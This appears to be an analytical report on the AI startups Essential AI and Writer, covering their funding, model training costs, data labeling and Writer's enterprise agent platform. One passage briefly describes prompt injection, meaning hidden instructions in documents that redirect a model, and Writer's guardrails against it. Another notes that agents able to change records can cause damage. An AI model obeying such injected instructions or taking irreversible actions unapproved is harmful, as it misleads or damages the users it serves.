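A large model could assign these labels well but far too slowly. The team had Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, label about 100 million documents, then trained a version with only 0.5 billion parameters to imitate it. The smaller model alone was 3.6 times as fast. Cutting its average output from 791 tokens to 51 multiplied the speed by another ten, and training it to work without written instructions multiplied it by another 1.4. Together, these changes made labeling 50 times as fast, going from 1.4 to 70 documents a second on each GPU.

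The labeling took about 90,000 GPU-hours, or a week on 512 of AMD's MI300X chips. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that is $180,000. The larger model would have needed about 4.5 million GPU-hours and $9 million, a seventh of the money Essential AI had raised.

On average, the small model agreed with two stronger models almost as often as its teacher did. Agreement was weaker on damage from converting web pages to plain text, where its score fell from 0.74 to 0.27 on a random sample (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement on subject labels stayed much higher. The mathematics filter kept only 0.5% of the pages but found 98% of the pages from a list of known mathematics sites.

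To see whether the filtered text makes better models, the researchers pretrained models of 2.3 billion parameters on general text, finished the training on one specialized dataset at a time, and compared test scores. The averages below are calculated from the paper's individual scores.

| Subject | Strongest rival dataset | Rival's average | Best filtered set's average | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
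| Mathematics | FineMath 3+ | 23.5% | 21.6% | −8.0% |
| Web pages about code | DCLM-baseline | 35.2% | 40.2% | +14.3% |
| Medicine | DCLM-baseline | 37.2% | 40.4% | +8.6% |
| Science and engineering | DCLM-baseline | 27.7% | 34.5% | +24.5% |

The whole improvement in code came from multiple-choice questions about computer science, and the models wrote programs no better than before. Each of the best sets combined the new labels with an existing quality classifier. Without that classifier, the code and medical sets scored slightly below DCLM-baseline, a general collection of web text. The labels make it quick to find pages on a subject, but they don't seem to replace a good measure of quality.

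### Rnj-1 and what it cost to train

Essential AI put this work into its own model, Rnj-1, in December 2025. The *Rnj-1* model card lists 8.3 billion parameters and 8.4 trillion tokens of pretraining, with Muon as the optimizer throughout. Training on another 380 billion tokens extended the length of text the model can handle from about 8,000 tokens to 32,000, and 150 billion tokens of examples taught it to follow instructions. The design closely follows Google's Gemma 3. The license lets anyone use, change or sell the model, and Essential AI says it kept the later training short so that others could specialize the model.

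Rnj-1's best result was on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in open-source software, of which it solved 20.8%. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B, a model of about the same size, solved 4.5% in Essential AI's own tests, according to The Decoder's *Transformer co-creator Vaswani unveils high-performance Rnj-1 coding model*. Qwen ran with its reasoning mode off, which probably lowered its score, and Essential AI had trained Rnj-1 specifically for this kind of work. In the model card, Essential AI calls Rnj-1 "an order of magnitude stronger" than models of its size, but it solved 4.6 times as many problems as Qwen.

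Those scores date from December 2025, when the best large models already solved about 80% of the same problems. A year later, the benchmark is of little use for ranking frontier models. Rnj-1 was strong for a model that could run on a laptop, but it had faults typical of models that small. It tended to write code unasked, was unreliable on facts, and sometimes misidentified itself as another company's model.

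The training formula gives an idea of the bill:

6 × 8.3 × 10⁹ × 8.4 × 10¹² ≈ 4.2 × 10²³ operations

A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need roughly 290,000 hours, and a thousand such chips would need about 12 days. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $0.6 million, less than 1% of what the company had raised.

The figure depends on the chip, which the model card does not name. Essential AI ran its Muon experiments on Google's TPU v5p, and the other two papers used AMD's MI300X. In the Muon experiments, each TPU reached close to half its maximum speed, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate, the run would take about 500,000 TPU-hours and cost about $1 million at the same hourly price.

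As before, failed runs, experiments, data and salaries are extra. The Muon paper estimates that the final run may account for as little as 20% of the computing once the search for good settings is included, which would raise the computing cost from $0.6 million to $3 million. Ten researchers at an assumed $400,000 each would add $4 million a year. Even so, $65 million could pay for several models like this one. Essential AI trained a good small model despite rising frontier costs, but those costs ruled out a large one.

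Two of the three chipmakers that had invested in the company therefore got its computing work. As far as the papers show, NVIDIA did not, so the objection about circular funding fits its stake here poorly. AMD also got publicity. AMD's *Pretraining Just Got Smarter* promoted the reflection paper, and its *Data Curation Just Got Smarter* (2025) quoted an Essential AI engineer praising a cluster of 1,024 MI300X chips.

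### Paying for open models

Essential AI argues that a few companies should not control AI, and that others can keep up only if models, data and methods are open. In its dataset paper, the company adds that developers of open-weight models rarely reveal what they trained on, so outsiders cannot reproduce the models or check them properly. Essential AI has been more open than most of these developers, releasing the labeled data and the labeling model as well as Rnj-1.

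It is much less clear how a company makes money this way. OpenRouter's *EssentialAI*, a page on a marketplace for model access, listed Rnj-1 at $0.15 per million tokens. Even if Essential AI received all of that revenue, customers would have to process nearly 4 trillion tokens to cover just the $0.6 million run. The license does not require hosting companies to pay Essential AI anything. Demand does not seem to have been strong either, and OpenRouter notes that no provider has served the model since 23 July 2026.

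Open releases can benefit a company indirectly by attracting staff, consulting work or a partner, such as a chipmaker, that profits when people use more AI. NVIDIA already gives away its Nemotron models because it profits from that use, but Essential AI had no chips to sell. There is no public record of Essential AI raising another round after its Series A or releasing a successor to Rnj-1.

By June 2026 the Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman had reported, in *Nvidia acquires Essential AI team including Transformer coauthor Ashish Vaswani*, that NVIDIA had quietly acquired the company's team and that Vaswani would work on Nemotron. The deal sounds like an acquihire, and the team is a good fit for Nemotron, which needs the cheaper pretraining, better data and small open models that the team had been studying. According to one of Goldman's sources, "taking Ashish/Essential away from AMD was also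 a motivator". Goldman gives no price and relies on unnamed sources, so the motive in particular is uncertain. If the report is right, AMD's small stake had brought it a customer and some good publicity but did not let it stop a competitor from hiring the people who used its chips.

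## Writer: low-cost business models and an unconfirmed NVIDIA stake

Writer trained its models on NVIDIA's chips with NVIDIA's software, while Essential AI used AMD and Google chips, according to its papers. Yet NVIDIA invested in Essential AI, and there is no public confirmation that NVIDIA ever owned shares in Writer.

### Who owns Writer

Writer named 13 investors when it announced its $200 million Series C in November 2024, and NVIDIA was not among them. Three led the round. The others were B Capital, the venture arms of Adobe, Citi, IBM, Salesforce and Workday, and four existing shareholders: Accenture, Balderton, Insight Partners and Vanguard. Fenwick, the law firm that represented Writer, does not list NVIDIA among the round's investors either. SceneNow's *San Francisco-Based AI Startup Writer Raises $100 Million* names seven investors in the 2023 Series B, and NVIDIA is not one of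 them.

Writer's description of its backers ends with "and others", so NVIDIA could hold a small undisclosed stake. But a startup has good reason to advertise NVIDIA as a shareholder, as AI21 did, and Writer named investors far less useful to an AI company.

The two companies have worked together in other ways. In *Startup Pens Generative AI Success Story With NVIDIA NeMo*, Patel, an NVIDIA employee, describes Writer as a user of NeMo, NVIDIA's software for building language models, and as a member of the Inception programme, but does not mention an investment. NVIDIA also distributes at least one of Writer's models. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Palmyra Creative, a model for imaginative writing, was available as an NVIDIA NIM, a package that combines a model with the software to run it. NVIDIA's catalog labels the model as a third party's work. Salesforce Ventures, an investor in Writer,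 lists NVIDIA as one of Writer's customers in *Welcome, Writer!* (2024). People who compile lists of NVIDIA's holdings may have mistaken one of these ties for a stake.

### From marketing copy to business software

Waseem AlShikh grew up in Syria and started college in Lebanon without speaking English, so he wrote a program to summarize his thousand-page textbooks. In 2014 he told this story to May Habib, an entrepreneur he had met in Dubai, and they agreed to start a company that would help marketing departments write. According to Patel, their first Transformer model had 128 million parameters, took almost six months to build and "barely worked". Writer dates its founding to 2020. AlShikh said NeMo cut the time to build a new billion-parameter model from four and a half months to 16 days.

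Demand grew quickly after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Sacra's *Writer* estimates that annual recurring revenue rose from $2 million in 2022 to $16 million in 2023 and $47 million in November 2024, from more than 300 customers. The 2023 round reportedly valued Writer at $500 million to $750 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Writer reels in $200M for its generative AI toolkit* (2024), and the next one at $1.9 billion. The valuation rose roughly in line with revenue. It was still high, at about 40 times revenue, but Writer's revenue was growing, while AI21's was about the same size and had stopped growing.

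Several of Writer's shareholders also buy its product, including Accenture, Salesforce and Vanguard. This is the reverse of the circular funding that critics see at NVIDIA, where the investor sells to the startup. Some of these companies may have invested in Writer because they used its software. A shareholder's order is real revenue, but it is somewhat weaker evidence of demand than an order from a company with no stake.

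### How the platform works

Suppose an employee of an insurance company asks which open claims a new policy exclusion affects. Palmyra, Writer's family of models, was not trained on the insurer's files, so the platform must first find the relevant documents and give them to the model, a process called retrieval-augmented generation. The common method turns every passage into a list of numbers and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. This finds text on the same subject, but it may miss affected claims that never mention the exclusion.

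Writer's Knowledge Graph also stores relations between items. For example, an insurance exclusion may belong to a policy form that applies to certain contracts, some of which have open claims. The software can follow these links to find a claim that shares no wording with the question. Salesforce Ventures argues that this makes answers more accurate, which is plausible for questions that depend on several documents. It should matter less for simple lookups, and a missing link can keep the software from finding the right document.

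The model then writes an answer from what the software retrieved. A set of checks around the model, called guardrails, adds citations and protects against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document to redirect the model. Customers can build their own applications on top of this system with little programming.

To act in other software, the model writes a structured request that names a function and its inputs, such as "update claim" with a claim number. A program outside the model carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. Writer launched Action Agent in July 2025 for work that takes many such steps. An agent that can change records can also do damage. For their latest model, Writer's researchers recommend running code in isolation, limiting the available tools and asking a person to approve anything irreversible.

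### What Palmyra X5 cost

Writer has long said that it can train good models cheaply. In October 2024 it released Palmyra X 004, which it had trained "at a fraction of the cost" of its rivals' models by using synthetic data (text generated by models). The model ranked first on Berkeley's leaderboard for tool calling, which tests whether a model picks the right function and fills in the right inputs, and near the top of HELM, Stanford's broader set of tests. The Berkeley result is more relevant to Writer because the company sells agents.

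Writer gave two accounts of how it trained Palmyra X5, its April 2025 model. Its product director, Matan-Paul Shetrit, told SiliconANGLE (2025) that the company had used only synthetic data and $1 million of GPU time. But Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, which contains the company's answers to the research center's questionnaire, gives a total cost of $7–8 million and describes the data as a mixture of public web text, licensed data and synthetic data. Writer used the synthetic data mainly to fine-tune the model for business subjects.

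X5 has 456 billion parameters, about 50 billion of them active for each token, and Writer pretrained it on 4 trillion tokens:

6 × 50 × 10⁹ × 4 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about three times the computing behind Essential AI's Rnj-1. The run took four weeks on 512 NVIDIA GPUs, or about 340,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, it would cost $1.02 million, so Shetrit's figure probably covered only the final run. The larger total is about $6 million for computing plus $1.5 million for research and development. Writer lists 22 people on the model's team, eight of them AI researchers. Since $1.5 million would pay such a team for only a few months, the total probably leaves out most salaries.

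Some of Writer's answers are inconsistent. To finish training in 340,000 GPU-hours, each GPU would have had to sustain almost 10¹⁵ operations a second, about two and a half times the usual speed of an H100. Lower-precision arithmetic could explain a faster run, but Writer says in one answer that some of the chips were older A100s. It also says the whole project, including experiments, took 3 × 10²⁵ operations. At normal speeds and $3 per GPU-hour, that would have cost more than $60 million. The exponent may be a slip, since 3 × 10²⁴ operations would have cost about $6 million, which matches the stated cost. Stanford scores companies on whether they disclose such figures, not on their accuracy.

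Even $8 million is only 4% of the Series C, so a company of Writer's size could afford to pretrain a useful language model for business in 2025, though at several times the advertised price.

### Palmyra X6 and its Chinese base

In August 2026 Writer released Palmyra X6, a flagship model that it had not pretrained. The model is a modified version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters from the Chinese company Z.ai. Du, Kamble and colleagues (2026) explain in *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* that post-training a strong existing model on good data is now often enough.

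Their data consists of recorded attempts at tasks such as financial research, data analysis and answering questions from documents. A teacher model solves a task, and the software reduces the teacher's solution to an outline without the answer, the numbers or the inputs to each tool. A student model is given this outline and tries to solve the same task with working tools. A judge model scores each attempt three times, and a filter removes attempts that copied the outline. Writer does not give the size of the final set, but in one experiment a stricter filter kept 37% of the examples and left 240, which implies about 650 before filtering.

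Training a huge model on so few examples can damage abilities it already has. Writer's method, anchored supervised fine-tuning, limits this risk by minimizing:

loss = −average(w × log p) + 0.1 × D

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the next token of an example. The weight w equals p, but the software treats it as a constant. Ordinary fine-tuning uses −log p alone, which is 4.6 for a token with a probability of 1% and 0.7 for one at 50%, so the most surprising tokens count most. With the weight, those values become about 0.05 and 0.35, so training mostly reinforces what the model was already likely to produce. D measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of a frozen copy of GLM-5.2.

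Writer went through the 650 examples once, 16 at a time, which makes about 40 updates. Even if every example filled the maximum length of 65,536 tokens, training would take roughly 10¹⁹ operations, about a hundred-thousandth of X5's final run. Generating the examples and testing a dozen earlier recipes took more computation, but Writer still made a very large saving on pretraining.

X6 beat the previous default model in Writer's agent product on all six public benchmarks the team used. Its lead was 0.320 on MCP-Atlas, a tool-use test scored from 0 to 1, and 0.305 on FinanceBench. Because X6 also has a new base, a customer cannot tell from these gains how much Writer's own training contributed. Du and colleagues do compare X6 with GLM-5.2 on FORTRESS, a set of 500 dangerous requests written by experts. GLM-5.2 scored 58.4 for safety and X6 scored 55.4. A standing instruction that Writer adds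 automatically raised X6's score to 67.0, but a competitor could imitate an instruction much more easily than a better model.

Writer's choice of base model could worry the banks and insurers it sells to. Z.ai is on a US blacklist, according to *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* (James, 2026). Writer generated its training data and trained X6 in the United States, and running a downloaded model does not by itself send anything to its original developer. Biases from the original training are harder to rule out. In English, X6 wrote substantive criticism of political leaders, but Du and colleagues found its behavior varied by language.

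NVIDIA still benefits from this work, since Writer trained X6 on 64 NVIDIA H200 chips. But James describes GLM-5.2 as powered by chips from Huawei, a Chinese competitor. If that includes pretraining, Writer's change of method moved the most expensive stage from NVIDIA's hardware to Huawei's.

### Why not use a frontier model directly?

A large company can buy access to a frontier model without Writer, or download GLM-5.2 and adapt it. Habib answered this kind of objection in 2024. "Larger datasets are hitting their ceiling", she said in Enterprise AI World's *Writer Introduces New Frontier Model Palmyra X 004 to Offer Intelligent Action*, predicting that progress would come from precise training and better designs. Her prediction has held up poorly, since frontier models kept improving and Writer itself now depends on another company's large pretraining run.

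Writer's current answer is mainly about price. SiliconANGLE's *Writer launches major agentic AI improvements with Palmyra X6 flagship model* (2026) gives average scores from nine of Writer's evaluations, along with prices. The last column shows what a hypothetical agent task that reads a million tokens and writes 50,000 would cost at those prices.

| Model | Average score | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Cost of the task |
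|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palmyra X6 | 0.87 | $2.00 | $8 | $2.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.86 | $3.00 | $15 | $3.75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.80 | $5.00 | $15 | $5.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 0.77 | $2.50 | $10 | $3.00 |

X6 is cheaper than all three, though only a fifth cheaper than Gemini, and the makers of the other models have since released stronger ones. X6 is also more expensive than its predecessor, X5. At the launch prices VentureBeat reported for X5, $0.60 and $6, the same task would have cost $0.90.

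Writer can save more by changing the harness, the software that decides how an agent carries out each request. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, each step adds 5,000 tokens to its record, and the model rereads the whole record every time. The model then reads 5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20), or 1.05 million tokens. If the harness halves what each step adds, the cost of reading also halves, whichever model does the work. Writer estimates that X6 and the new harness together reduce the cost of basic tasks by up to 50%, according to The Next Web's *Writer bets on cheaper AI agents with Palmyra X6*. AI21 makes much the same offer with Maestro, and dropped its own models to concentrate on it.

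The rest of Writer's case is convenience and control. It offers retrieval, checks and spending limits in one product, and it promises not to train on customers' data. A company with a strong engineering team could build most of this itself, but many would rather not. How much customers gain is uncertain, because the figures Writer cites differ widely. It claimed an average ninefold return on investment in its 2024 funding announcement, while Habib told AWS that a Forrester study had found a return of 333%, or $4.33 back for each dollar.

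Sales would be better evidence, but there is no public revenue figure for 2026 to compare with Sacra's estimate from November 2024, and no reliable staff count. In March 2026, *This Founder Bet Against the ChatGPT Hype* (Sheridan, 2026) still gave Writer's valuation as $1.9 billion, the figure from its Series C. Everything-PR's *Writer AI* (2026) repeated that valuation in August and put total funding at $369 million. That is about $43 million more than the sum of the rounds through 2024, so the higher total needs better evidence. The profile's headline described Writer as a company that "Builds Its Own Models", and Writer released X6 six days later.
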